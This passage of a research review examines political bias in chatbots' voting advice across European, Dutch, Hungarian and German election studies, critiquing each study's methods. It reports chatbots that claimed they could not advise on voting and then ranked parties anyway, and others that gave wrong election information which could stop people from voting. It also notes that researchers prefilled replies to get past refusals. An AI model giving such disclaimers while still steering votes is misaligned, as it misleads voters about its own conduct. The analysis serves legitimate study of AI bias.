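Such a result depends heavily on which names are offered. In Spain, Sweden and the Netherlands, the right-wing option was Abascal, Åkesson or Wilders, who all lead radical-right parties, while the left-wing option came from a long-established party. The test left out Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the leader of Spain's main conservative party, and Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's conservative prime minister. A model that avoids radical parties but otherwise favours neither left nor right would choose the left-wing option in all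 three countries. In Poland, the test left out Donald Tusk, the centrist prime minister. In Belgium, Magnette leads a French-speaking party and De Wever a Flemish one, so most voters never have to choose between them.

The German pair is the fairest of the ten because Scholz and Merz led the main centre-left and centre-right parties. All four models chose Scholz almost every time they answered, so the use of radical opponents in other pairs can't fully explain the lean.

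However, Scholz was also the sitting chancellor, and a model might favour the more prominent name. Sánchez and Ciolacu headed their governments too, and both did well. On the right, De Wever became Belgium's prime minister only in February 2025, after three of the four models had come out. Meloni had headed Italy's government since 2022, and the right had its best result there with Claude and one of its best with Mistral and Gemini. Prominence may therefore have helped, but GPT-4o and Gemini still preferred Schlein, the leader of the opposition. A better design would pair several politicians from each country, chosen by their measured distance from the centre, for example with the Chapel Hill Expert Survey (CHES), in which political scientists place European parties on numerical policy scales.

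Some of the ties are also ambiguous. A model that always picks the first name will split its votes 50–50 if the order is switched in half of the runs. Gemini's 50–50 in Czechia and 51–49 in the Netherlands might mean that it had no preference, or that it chose only by order. Ricciuti reports the totals without separating the two orders.

A single sentence about the voter reversed many of the models' default choices. When the prompt asked the models to impersonate a "very stupid and ignorant" person, Gemini's vote in Germany went from 98–2 for Scholz to 63–37 for Merz, and Claude chose the right-wing candidate in nine of the ten countries. Asking for a "very intelligent and knowledgeable" person changed much less, though GPT-4o refused more often. Ricciuti suggests that the models may associate right-wing voting with ignorance.

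A recent German test shows that a model's default need not favour the left. Before the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt, Fratzscher (2026) asked SuperGrok 4.1, ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Microsoft's Copilot and DeepSeek what different future governments would do for the economy and society. Only SuperGrok recommended the AfD. The study, *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, was published by DIW, an economic research institute in Berlin.

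Figures from DIW show that the chatbots disagreed widely about which government would be best for economic growth in the state. SuperGrok chose an absolute majority for the AfD and predicted that it would add 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points to growth by 2031. ChatGPT and Claude both chose a coalition of CDU, SPD and Greens, and predicted that an AfD government would reduce growth by at least 3 points. But in the 2025 own-answer test, grok-3-mini had matched the Greens at 66% and the AfD at 11%. The two tests used different versions of Grok and asked different questions, so it's impossible to tell whether the model changed or whether forecasting a government's effects produces a different political lean from answering 38 policy statements.

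## What did chatbots say about the parties in the 2024 European Parliament elections?

The European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June 2024 let researchers test chatbots on many party systems at once. Voters in the 27 member states choose national parties, most of which join cross-national groups in the Parliament. From left to right, the seven groups of the outgoing Parliament were The Left, the Greens/European Free Alliance (Greens/EFA), the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), the liberal Renew Europe, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and the radical-right Identity and Democracy (ID).

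The parties ranked differently depending on what researchers asked or measured. Open models' answers to the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting advice questionnaire, matched the Greens' positions most closely and the AfD's least. ChatGPT rated the centre-right above the far left, but it mentioned the radical right most often.

All these results describe models that have since been replaced. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues warn in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that companies often update commercial models without telling users, so a measurement of bias can quickly go out of date.

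### Open models and the German Wahl-O-Mat

Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera (2024), in *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five open models for their own answers to the election's 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements. The models were Mistral 7B and a small and a large version each of Llama 2 and Llama 3. They had to answer "yes", "neutral" or "no", in German and in English. To prevent refusals, the researchers began each reply with the words "My opinion in one word:" and had the model complete it. Voters can't do this in an ordinary chat window, so they might never see some of these answers.

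The researchers compared the answers with those of the 14 German parties then in the Parliament. The table shows match scores in percent for the two Llama 3 models. A dash means no figure is available.

| Party | Llama 3 70B, German | Llama 3 70B, English | Llama 3 8B, German | Llama 3 8B, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 88 | 87 | – | – |
| Pirate Party | 87 | 86 | – | 84 |
| Volt (pro-European, progressive) | – | 91 | – | 82 |
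| The Left | 79 | – | – | – |
| Die PARTEI | – | – | 64 | 79 |
| SPD | – | – | 63 | 72 |
| AfD | 21 | 17 | 30 | – |

The large Llama 3's highest and lowest match scores are both far outside the range of roughly 37% to 63% that random answers usually produce. Averaged over all the models, the Greens had the highest match in both languages and the AfD the lowest. Mistral 7B and the small Llama 2 had more moderate scores, and neither exceeded 75% with any party in German.

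Neutral answers explain part of that moderation, because each one earns half the points with any party that takes a side. Suppose a model is neutral on a share *k* of the statements and matches a party at *s* on the others. If the party always takes a side, the model's overall match score is

*k*/2 + (1 − *k*)*s*.

A model that matches one party at 80% and another at 20% when it takes a position has a gap of 60 points. If it answers "neutral" to three quarters of the statements, the scores become 57.5% and 42.5%, and the gap shrinks to 15 points, even though its answers to the remaining statements are the same.

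The small Llama 2 model answered "neutral" to English prompts so consistently that Rettenberger and colleagues left it out of the English comparison, and the large one was nearly as neutral. Mistral 7B never answered "no" in English, and it scored around 60% to 70% with most parties. Rettenberger and colleagues call this pattern balanced, but a model that only agrees or stays neutral will get similar scores with different parties whenever most of them support the statements it agrees with.

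They conclude that larger models give clearer answers and align more with the left, while smaller ones often stay neutral. Their results only partly support this. In English, the small Llama 3 never answered "neutral", while the large Llama 2 mostly did, so model generation mattered more than size. Within Llama 3, the effect of size also depended on the language. In German, the large model scored 9 points lower with the AfD than the small one. In English, the two models' scores with the Pirate Party differed by one scoring point out of 76.

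The effect of language isn't stable either. In 2024 the models were generally more neutral in English. Exler and colleagues, who included all three of these researchers, used nearly the same prompt on the 2025 questionnaire and counted more neutral answers in German. On that same questionnaire, Kurtulus and Kruspe found higher scores in German, which suggests fewer neutral answers. These tests give no reason to expect models to be generally more political in one language than in the other.

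Rettenberger and colleagues say their central finding is that the models are "similarly biased, with low variances". For a typical party, the models' scores had a standard deviation of 7.4 points in German and 5.2 in English. But the scores of respondents who answered at random would vary about as much, so the small spread alone doesn't show that the models share a bias. Neutral answers also push scores together, which may be why the spread was smaller in English. The better evidence of a shared bias is that all the models scored low with the AfD.

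The researchers also turned the average match scores into seats in a 720-seat Parliament. Greens/EFA received 280 seats, the EPP 128, Renew 95, non-attached members 76, The Left 61, S&D 51 and ID 29. These totals depend partly on how many German parties each group contains. If a respondent matched all 14 parties equally, each party would get about 51 seats. The SPD is the only German party in S&D, so its 51 seats are average. Greens/EFA includes the Greens, the Pirates, Volt, the small ecological party ÖDP and part of Die PARTEI, so it would receive well over 200 seats even from a respondent with no preference. The AfD is also the only German party in its group, ID, so its 29 seats are a clearer sign of a lean, in this case against the party.

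The results also depend on the choice of statements. By a rough count, a quarter of them concern how much power the EU should have, such as whether it may levy its own taxes, whether Germany should leave the euro and whether foreign policy decisions should need unanimity. Volt's 91% with the large Llama 3 may therefore reflect support for European integration as much as left-wing views.

### ChatGPT's ratings of the parties in 27 countries

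*Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (Haman and Školník, 2024) tested how ChatGPT and Gemini rate political parties. The chatbots were given a list of a country's parties with seats in the European Parliament and had to produce a table showing each party's European group, whether a voter should vote for it, from 0 ("No, definitely not") to 10 ("Yes, definitely"), and its positive impact on society, also from 0 to 10. They also had to justify the scores.

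Haman and Školník sent this prompt in English once a day for each of the 27 countries. They tested ChatGPT (GPT-4o) from 24 May to 19 June 2024 and the free version of Gemini from 27 May to 19 June. ChatGPT never refused, and its average scores were as follows.

| Group, from left to right | Recommendation | Impact on society | Lowest and highest recommendation | Ratings counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
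| The Left | 5.33 | 5.90 | 2–7 | 427 |
| Greens/EFA | 7.06 | 7.57 | 4–9 | 479 |
| S&D | 6.75 | 7.01 | 4–8 | 786 |
| Renew | 6.39 | 6.65 | 4–9 | 1,099 |
| EPP | 6.16 | 6.47 | 3–8 | 1,104 |
| ECR | 4.37 | 4.84 | 2–7 | 398 |
| ID | 2.78 | 3.09 | 2–4 | 216 |

Haman and Školník describe this as a bias towards left-wing and centrist parties, but The Left scored below the EPP. The four groups from the Greens to the EPP scored within one point of each other, and the scores drop sharply on either side of them. ChatGPT therefore favoured mainstream parties over radical ones, with a slight lean to the left among the mainstream parties. It rated the radical right much lower than the radical left, with ID scoring 2.6 points below The Left.

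Both The Left and the EPP had parties on the list in 13 countries. In 12 of them, the best-rated EPP party scored higher than the best-rated party from The Left, so the gap between the two groups isn't just an effect of averaging over different countries. In Germany, for example, the CDU got 7.0 and Die Linke 5.5, and in Greece the conservative New Democracy got 7.3 and Syriza 6.0. The exception was the Netherlands, where The Left's member was the Party for the Animals.

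ChatGPT gave its highest score to a Greens/EFA party in ten countries, an S&D party in seven, a Renew party in four and a party from the centre-right EPP in six: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Lithuania, Poland and Romania. No party from The Left, ECR or ID came first. ChatGPT would therefore have appeared more left-wing in a study of Germany or Spain alone than in a study of Poland alone.

ChatGPT also gave very different scores to parties in the same group on the right, and not every party to the right of the EPP scored low. The Czech Civic Democrats (ODS) and Spain's Vox both belonged to ECR, but ODS scored 6.6 and Vox scored 2.7, slightly below the ID average.

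Small parties often got low scores even when they had much in common with a highly rated one. Germany's Greens, Volt and the Pirate Party all sat in Greens/EFA, but ChatGPT gave them 8.1, 6.4 and 5.6 respectively. Die PARTEI got 3.8. But in the Wahl-O-Mat test, the large Llama 3 matched the Pirates almost as closely as it matched the Greens, and the small one matched Die PARTEI at 79% in English. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a model's answer about whether people should vote for a party could reflect the party's size, experience or chances of winning, which the Wahl-O-Mat ignores.

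ChatGPT may also have had less information about small parties. Its recommendation scores for the Greek green party Kosmos ranged from 1 to 6 on different days, with an average of 3.4, while Germany's SPD got a 7 almost every day. This variation suggests that the scores for Kosmos were guesses, and a voter could have received very different advice about the party depending on the day they asked.

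The request for each party's European group gives a rough check on this knowledge. ChatGPT named the right group in 84% of cases, and Haman and Školník excluded the other 16% from the group averages. They attribute the errors mainly to recent changes that ChatGPT's training data didn't cover and to small parties with a single seat. Among parties with more than five seats, ChatGPT was wrong only about Hungary's Fidesz, which had left its group. (Chalkidis tested knowledge of party positions more directly, with the EU and I questionnaire.)

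This exclusion could distort the averages. Small parties were more likely to drop out, and they often had low scores. Germany's Family Party, a member of the EPP, got 3.5, for example. If ChatGPT often put such parties in the wrong group, leaving them out raised their groups' averages. The effect on ID must be small or absent, because its 216 ratings correspond to eight parties rated on all 27 days, and the scores of its eight members, from 2.1 for the AfD to 3.4 for Italy's Lega, average exactly 2.78.

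The list also left out some important parties. Haman and Školník included only parties with seats in the outgoing Parliament, so ChatGPT didn't rate Portugal's Chega or Geert Wilders's PVV, which had won the Dutch national election in November 2023.

#### The reasons ChatGPT gave

Haman and Školník read the justifications and grouped them into themes. ChatGPT praised parties for supporting European integration, progressive social policy, environmental protection, economic growth and democratic government. It criticised others for far-right ideology, Euroscepticism, hostility to immigration, threats to democratic norms and links to controversial past regimes or ideologies.

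Haman and Školník call a pro-European stance one of the strongest predictors of a high score. Several parties' scores fit this. The Communist Party of Greece got 3.4 and the Czech communists 2.9, about as low as many radical-right parties, while pro-European conservatives in Lithuania got 7.8. But Volt, which campaigns for European integration above all, scored lower than the CDU. Haman and Školník didn't measure how well each theme predicted the scores. CHES places parties separately on European integration and on the left-right scale, so it could be used to test which of the two explains the scores better. The analysis would also have to include party size.

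ChatGPT's explanations may also be plausible without describing what produced the ratings. The prompt told it to put the justifications below the table of scores. Language models write text in order, so if ChatGPT followed that instruction, it wrote the scores before the reasons.

A 0-to-10 rating can only be called biased relative to a benchmark. One possible benchmark is equal scores for all parties, though few voters would consider every party equally worth voting for. Another is a survey asking people in each country to rate the same parties. Haman and Školník used neither as an explicit benchmark, so their test shows which parties ChatGPT preferred, but not how far its preferences were from the electorate's. Repeating the test daily with the same wording doesn't solve this.

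#### Gemini's refusals

Gemini answered only 139 of 648 prompts, or 21%. Otherwise it usually replied that it was still learning how to answer the question and suggested Google Search. Haman and Školník received the same reply when they asked "What are elections?" The restrictions on Gemini's answers left too few ratings to analyse.

The refusals varied widely between countries. Gemini answered 17 of 24 prompts about Cyprus, 13 about the Netherlands and 11 each about Germany and Italy, but only one about Poland. It answered none about Bulgaria, Czechia, Estonia, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania or Spain. Since every prompt was in English and followed the same template, the language of the question can't explain the differences. The names of the countries or parties may have triggered the block in some cases but not others.

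### Which parties the chatbots mentioned

In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked short, neutral questions and counted which parties and politicians appeared in the answers. Unlike a party-rating test, which asks for a table of scores that most voters don't ask for, this method didn't require the chatbot to judge anyone. A critical mention counted as much as a favourable one.

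The team sent queries to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal in the days before the election. It also asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, in each country's main language, which parties the Parliament has, which of them is best, which side would win the election and how the user should vote.

Unlike ChatGPT, Copilot could search the web. The European part of the study produced 1,455 pages of search results but only 128 chatbot answers. Fewer than half of ChatGPT's answers named a relevant party, politician or group.

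Damião and colleagues used CHES to sort the mentions into five political families. They compared each family's share of mentions with its share of news coverage, seats predicted by polls, and seats won in the 2019 election. The table gives these shares in percent, calculated from the differences they report.

| Family | ChatGPT | Copilot | Google | News coverage | Polls | 2019 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
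| Radical left | 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Mainstream left | 14 | 20 | 7 | 17 | 18 | 21 |
| Greens | 19 | 26 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Mainstream right | 29 | 28 | 27 | 38 | 41 | 39 |
| Radical right | 33 | 23 | 48 | 31 | 23 | 16 |

Nearly half of the mentions in Google's results were of the radical right, a far larger share than in any of the three benchmarks. The result for ChatGPT is less clear, because the radical right's share of mentions was 10 points above its share in the polls but only 2 points above its share of news coverage. In Copilot's answers, its share was about the same as in the polls. Both chatbots gave the Greens a far larger share of mentions than the news or the polls did.

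The way Damião and colleagues classify the parties may account for much of ChatGPT's result. They put both ECR and ID in the radical right, and both the EPP and Renew in the mainstream right. If a chatbot answered the question about the Parliament's parties by naming each of the seven groups once, and each name counted as one mention, the radical right and the mainstream right would each get 29% of mentions and the other three families 14% each. ChatGPT's figures are close to this for every family except the radical left, which got only 4%. A complete and neutral list of groups would therefore appear to favour the radical right, because its share of mentions would be 13 points higher than its share of seats in 2019.

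The statistical evidence about the chatbots is also weak. If every mention counts as a separate observation, ChatGPT mentioned radical-right parties significantly more than their share of the 2019 seats, and Green parties significantly more than their share in the polls. But mentions in the same answer aren't independent. When Damião and colleagues compared whole queries instead, none of ChatGPT's differences from the three benchmarks was significant. That doesn't show that ChatGPT was balanced, because a test with so few questions could easily miss a real skew.

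The study also gives conflicting accounts of which ChatGPT model it tested and when. The main text describes GPT-4o and the week before the election, but a table of the study's set-up lists ChatGPT-3.5 and dates the automated European runs to 2 June 2025, almost a year after the vote. If the table is right, more than half of the chatbot answers may not have been available to voters during the campaign.

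The figures for refusals by country come from the questions that the researchers typed in by hand.

| Country | ChatGPT refused | Copilot refused |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 50% | 25% |
| Germany | 50% | 25% |
| Ireland | 17% | 50% |
| Poland | 50% | 25% |
| Portugal | 50% | 25% |

With four questions per country, a single refusal can change a figure by 25 percentage points, so these differences are much less informative than Gemini's hundreds of refusals. They also don't match the same study's totals of 10% for ChatGPT and 20% for Copilot. The most useful result is that ChatGPT refused some questions in the chat window but none through the programming interface that researchers use for automated tests. Studies that rely on that interface may therefore overstate how often voters get an answer.

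Damião and colleagues cite research on news coverage to argue that visibility can influence votes whatever the tone, but they didn't measure tone. A chatbot that names the AfD to warn against it could therefore give the party many mentions in their study and a very low score in Haman and Školník's test. In the US part of the study, before the 2024 presidential election, the chatbots rarely named parties or candidates, while Google's results strongly favoured issues that matter more to Republican voters.

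### What happened when voters' questions were plain and direct

Democracy Reporting International's *Are Chatbots misinforming us about the European Elections?* (2024) tested Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 roughly two months before the vote. The organisation asked each chatbot ten questions in ten languages, making 400 queries in total. Most of the questions concerned practical matters such as registration and postal voting. The organisation's staff graded the answers.

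| Chatbot | Incorrect | Partly correct | Acceptable | No answer | Acceptable, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 12 | 15 | 73 | 0 | 73% |
| Gemini | 12 | 15 | 39 | 34 | 59% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 5 | 16 | 70 | 9 | 77% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 2 | 18 | 78 | 2 | 80% |

These grades are fairly generous, because a vague answer counted as acceptable if it contained no errors. Some mistakes could have stopped people from voting. Three of the four chatbots explained how to vote by post in Portugal, where this wasn't possible, and Gemini gave a wrong election date in four languages. Other answers implied that voters had to register, even though registration was automatic.

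A smaller check just before the election found similar problems. For *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (Reuters Institute, 2024), journalism researchers at Oxford asked ChatGPT, Gemini and the search chatbot Perplexity six questions in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Gemini usually declined to answer. Perplexity wrongly told Italian users that they could vote for more than one party. Doing so would have invalidated their ballots. The researchers stress that these were examples, not a systematic study.

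The chatbots did better on political advice. Three of Democracy Reporting International's questions named a concern (immigration, climate change, or the economy and inequality) and asked which party to vote for. The chatbots refused, gave general advice such as reading the party programmes, or summarised the positions of the European groups. They described the parties in detail most often when asked about climate change. Very rarely, a chatbot gently recommended a group on one of these issues.

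A voter who asked ChatGPT an ordinary question therefore might not have seen the lean that Haman and Školník found. They required a number for every party, and GPT-4o gave one every day. Earlier versions of ChatGPT mostly avoided choosing a party when someone only named a concern. Nobody gave both prompts to the same version, so the difference could come from the model or from the form of the question. A single concern also gives a chatbot little basis for choosing a party, since someone worried about immigration may want more of it or less.

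## Which parties do chatbots recommend to voters who describe their views?

A chatbot can base its voting advice on the views a voter describes rather than on any preference of its own. The Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) tested whether popular chatbots do this before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025. The chatbots most often recommended the far-right PVV, led by Geert Wilders. Going by the own-answer tests, one would expect the opposite, because far-right parties nearly always matched the models' answers least.

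### The Dutch audit

For its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral. Staff took policy statements from StemWijzer and Kieskompas and invented voters whose answers fitted the positions of particular parties. They gave these profiles to the chatbots, asked each for a top three of parties to vote for, and checked whether the advice matched the party behind the profile. A good adviser would name the CDA, the Christian Democrats, for a voter whose answers fitted that party's positions.

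This design avoids a weakness of tests that treat a VAA's result as the correct answer. If a profile copies a party's answers exactly, that party comes first under any proximity model, however the formula scores neutral answers or important issues. Only a party with identical answers can tie with it.

Press accounts disagree about the number of profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check* for Euronews reports 200 for each party in the Dutch parliament. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports 1,500 in total. Parliament had 15 parties, so 200 each would make 3,000, twice Al Jazeera's figure. One outlet may have counted the profiles from the two questionnaires together and the other separately, but neither explains its figure. Both numbers are large enough to rule out chance as an explanation for the main result.

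The chatbots put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, the joint list of the Greens and Labour, first in over 56% of cases, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release on the test, *AP warns* (2025). One unnamed chatbot did so in over 80%. If all four received the same profiles, the other three averaged about 48%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. These add up to only 55%, so at least one must be rounded down.

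The chatbots gave first place much less often to D66, the Socialist Party, the conservative-liberal VVD and the Party for the Animals. They almost never chose the CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the orthodox Protestant SGP or Denk, even when a profile matched one of these parties exactly.

Each of the 15 parties had the same number of profiles, so an adviser who made no mistakes would recommend each party 6.7% of the time. The table compares this benchmark with the chatbots' advice and with the seats the parties later won.

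| Party | Named first | Adviser without mistakes | Excess recommendation, in points | Share of seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVV | 30% | 6.7% | +23 | 17% |
| GroenLinks-PvdA | 25% | 6.7% | +18 | 13% |
| All other parties together | under 44% | 86.7% | −43 | 69% |

Only 13.3% of the profiles were built for the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, but these two parties received 56% of the recommendations. Even if the chatbots got all of the two parties' own profiles right, the other 43 points must have come from profiles built for other parties. The chatbots therefore sent at least 49% of the other 13 parties' profiles to one of these two.

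The benchmark is slightly too strict. A party has only one set of answers per questionnaire, so some of the 200 different profiles must deviate from it, and for those StemWijzer itself might recommend a neighbouring party. But an unbiased adviser would make such mistakes in both directions, sending some CDA voters to the VVD and some VVD voters to the CDA, which wouldn't raise one party from 7% to 30%.

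### One party on each side takes its neighbours' voters

The chatbots assigned most left-wing progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-wing conservative ones to the PVV. They hardly ever recommended a centrist party. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect".

This error is different from a skew to the left. In a hypothetical country with four left-wing parties, two centrist parties and four right-wing parties, there are 100 voters, ten best matched to each party. One adviser makes no mistakes. A second leans left and moves eight centrist and 12 right-wing voters to the left-wing parties, spread evenly among them. A third sends the half of voters who are closer to the left to the largest left-wing party, and the other half to the largest right-wing party.

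| Adviser | Left | Centre | Right | Largest left-wing and largest right-wing party together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Leans left | 60 | 12 | 28 | 22 |
| Knows only two parties | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

The adviser who knows only two parties sends 80 of the 100 voters to the wrong party, while the adviser who leans left misdirects only 20. A researcher who only compared left with right would still call the two-party adviser balanced. The chatbots in the Dutch test resemble that adviser, though they are less extreme.

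The PVV's five-point lead over GroenLinks-PvdA might also reflect a small skew to the right, depending on how many profiles each side had. By a rough count, parliament had six parties on the right (PVV, VVD, BBB, FVD, JA21 and SGP) and five on the left (GroenLinks-PvdA, the Socialist Party, the Party for the Animals, Denk and Volt), with the others in between. The right then accounts for 40% of the profiles and the left for 33%. On this count there is no skew, because the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA each received three recommendations for every four profiles on their side. If D66 counts as left-wing, the two sides are equal in size and the PVV's lead would be a slight skew to the right. Neither count suggests that the chatbots favoured the left.

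Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project at the authority, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a well-known party on the voter's side may look like "a safe choice" to a language model. He also said models can fail to distinguish between parties with similar views.

A model asked for voting advice may also be predicting how the user will vote. Suppose a small party has 2% of the electorate and 30% of its voters hold a certain set of views, while a large party on the same side has 16% of the electorate and only 10% of its voters hold them. Voters with those views then make up 0.6% of the electorate in the small party and 1.6% in the large one. A model that has learned who votes for whom would therefore name the large party, and its prediction would be right for 73% of the two parties' voters who hold those views. This would still be poor advice, because the small party represents those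 views better. A model that always names the likelier party would also recommend the large party to all of these voters, though only 73% of them support it.

Size can't be the whole explanation, though. At the previous election, in 2023, the PVV won 37 seats, GroenLinks-PvdA 25 and the VVD 24, but the chatbots named the VVD far less often than GroenLinks-PvdA. According to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, the chatbots also recommended the right-wing JA21 surprisingly often, although it's a young party with relatively little media coverage. JA21 won one seat in 2023.

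### The election result and objections to the test

The election produced a much more divided parliament than the chatbots' advice would suggest. D66 and the PVV won 26 of the 150 seats each, the VVD 22, GroenLinks-PvdA 20 and the CDA 18. NKO's *Veelstemmig*, a public report from the Dutch national election study, describes a party system where the large mass parties have disappeared and small and medium-sized parties dominate. The chatbots rarely put D66 first and almost never the CDA, though the two parties together won 29% of the seats.

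That comparison needs care because the profiles don't represent the electorate. The SGP, with three seats, had as many imaginary voters as the PVV. A larger share of the actual electorate has views that fit the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA, which together won 31% of the seats. If the chatbots also recommended these parties to about half of the other voters, as in the test, they would recommend one of the two to about 65% of all voters. This assumes that they misdirect voters of large and small parties at the same rate. The figure would be lower if they advise VVD and D66 voters more accurately than SGP voters.

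The chatbots failed to recognise a CDA voter even when the profile copied the CDA's own answers, which should be the easiest case. Such profiles are unrealistic, because few people agree with the CDA on everything and few would paste 30 answers into a chat window. Someone who mentions only two or three concerns gives a model less information, so it may rely even more on familiar parties. Researchers can check this by using the answers of real survey respondents, as a German test of Gemini did.

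With a single prompt, the user also can't reject a suggestion or ask about smaller parties. The authority asked for three parties, so a voter who sees the CDA in second place at least learns that it is an option. The 56% figure counts only first places, so it doesn't show how often the correct party appeared lower on the list.

The results also apply only to the versions that the authority tested. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) notes that many people use StemWijzer or Kieskompas just days before an election, and its researchers expect the same of chatbots. A company can update its model between a test and those last days. Answers can also vary between users. At the Dutch radio station BNR, 47 employees put the same question to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* calls the results "anything but flawless".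 The combined figure also describes no single product well, because one chatbot's figure was over 80% while the others averaged about 48%.

Chatbot companies had said they were taking steps to stop their products from giving voting advice, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that these measures often don't work. It considers chatbots unsuitable for giving such advice, partly because outsiders can't find out why a voter received a particular recommendation. It wants systems that give voting advice to meet the EU's requirements for high-risk AI. Danish researchers who tested several leading chatbots in February and March 2026 also urged people to use them critically and cautiously, according to University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

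### Hungary: trouble recognising voters of the winning party

A smaller test with more repetition covered the 2026 Hungarian parliamentary election. The civil liberties organisation Liberties took questions from Voksmonitor, a Hungarian VAA, and wrote five belief profiles, one for each party in the race. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* reports that Liberties' researchers asked ChatGPT and Gemini two kinds of question. One asked directly which party the user should vote for, and the other asked for a percentage match with each party, as a VAA would show. They asked each question ten times per profile and chatbot, for a total of 200 answers.

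Both chatbots often failed to pick the right party, although the profiles matched the parties' positions exactly. They usually recognised voters of Fidesz, the governing party. But they often misclassified voters with the views of Tisza, the main opposition party, recommending other parties or leaving Tisza out. Tisza then won the election with a two-thirds majority. Simon doesn't claim that the chatbots affected the outcome, and they probably didn't, given the size of the victory.

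This result would fit a preference for parties that appear often in a model's training data, but not a simple preference for the largest parties. Fidesz had governed since 2010, while Tisza won its first seats in 2024, in the European Parliament. In the European ratings by Haman and Školník, ChatGPT's errors about party groups also came mainly from recent changes and small parties. Liberties' test can't separate this explanation from others, such as Tisza having less distinctive positions on the questions chosen.

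The evidence about Tisza comes from 40 answers to a single set of beliefs. Repeating a prompt shows how much a chatbot's answers vary, but not whether the difficulty lies with the party or with that profile. A stronger test would use many Tisza profiles, including some of voters who disagree with the party on some points, and would vary the order and wording of the statements.

Repeating the same prompt produced different party recommendations and very different match percentages for the same party. A chatbot's "72% match" may not come from any calculation, whereas anyone can recalculate a VAA's percentages.

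Both chatbots often began by saying that they couldn't tell users how to vote or calculate an exact match, but then ranked the parties. Simon suggests that the cautious opening may make the advice seem more trustworthy, though Liberties didn't test this on users. Researchers who count refusals by automatically searching answers for phrases such as "I can't tell you how to vote" would record many of these recommendations as refusals.

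Simon also criticises the chatbots for ignoring tactical voting, local candidates and possible coalitions. That criticism also applies to VAAs, since a proximity model doesn't consider whether a party can enter parliament. A chatbot could at least tell a voter that the closest party may fall below the electoral threshold.

### When is naming a party for a single issue bias?

Many voters will mention a single concern to a chatbot rather than all their views. Democracy Reporting International asked chatbots questions based on single concerns before Germany's federal election of February 2025. *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, by Weinmann and Allen, reports the answers, collected on 21 and 22 January 2025 from Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Perplexity and two versions of ChatGPT. Seven of the 22 questions were political. In six of those, the user named one concern and asked which party to vote for. The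 concerns were climate change, immigration, the economic crisis, the shortage of skilled labour, police violence and AI. The seventh was about the main election issues. The researchers asked every question in German and in English.

An answer counted as unbiased if it gave the positions of most of the seven main parties, or if it left out some parties but the chatbot didn't leave out the same ones every time. By this standard, ChatGPT 4.0 and Perplexity each gave 12 biased answers out of 14, ChatGPT 4.0 Turbo 10, Copilot 9 and Grok 2, while Gemini refused every political question. In total, 45 of the 70 answers from the five chatbots that replied were biased, which seems inconsistent with the paper's description of the responses as "largely non-partisan".

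Most of this bias was against left-wing parties, with the chatbots repeatedly omitting The Left, the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance or both. Yet The Left was among the parties that best matched the models' own answers in tests for the same election, so a model can give answers close to a party's programme and still fail to mention that party to a voter. On police violence, the omission may have kept voters from seeing one of the parties most relevant to the question.

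The exception was climate change, where five of the 12 answers suggested voting for the Greens or the SPD. Gemini refused both times and Copilot said the choice depended on personal preferences, so all five came from the eight answers given by the other four chatbots.

Whether these answers are partisan, as Weinmann and Allen call them, depends on what the voter meant. Someone who says they are concerned about climate change most likely wants more climate protection. If they care about nothing else, a VAA would rank the parties by their climate policies alone, and the Greens would be a reasonable answer. The SPD is harder to justify, because this voter would want the party with the strongest climate programme, and the Greens and the SPD can't both have it unless they are tied.

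Most voters care about more than climate. A voter who wants climate protection, lower taxes and stricter immigration rules may be closer to the CDU than to the Greens. One sentence about climate doesn't show these other views, so an accurate reply would state that the recommendation holds only if climate matters more to the voter than everything else. The reply could also include a question about what else the voter wants. Listing all seven parties would count as unbiased under Democracy Reporting International's rule, but it wouldn't help a voter much unless the list explained how the parties differ on climate.

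When several parties share a voter's answer to a single statement, a VAA gives each of them a score of 100%. An adviser who always recommends the same one of these parties favours it, even though each recommendation is defensible. The clearest evidence of this comes from Japan's lower house election of 8 February 2026. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) sent 36,300 invented voter profiles to five model versions from OpenAI, Google and xAI, with web search switched on. Each prompt gave the voter's gender, region and type of area and asked the model to choose one of eleven parties. Except in a small control group, the prompts also gave the voter's most important issue and opinion on it.

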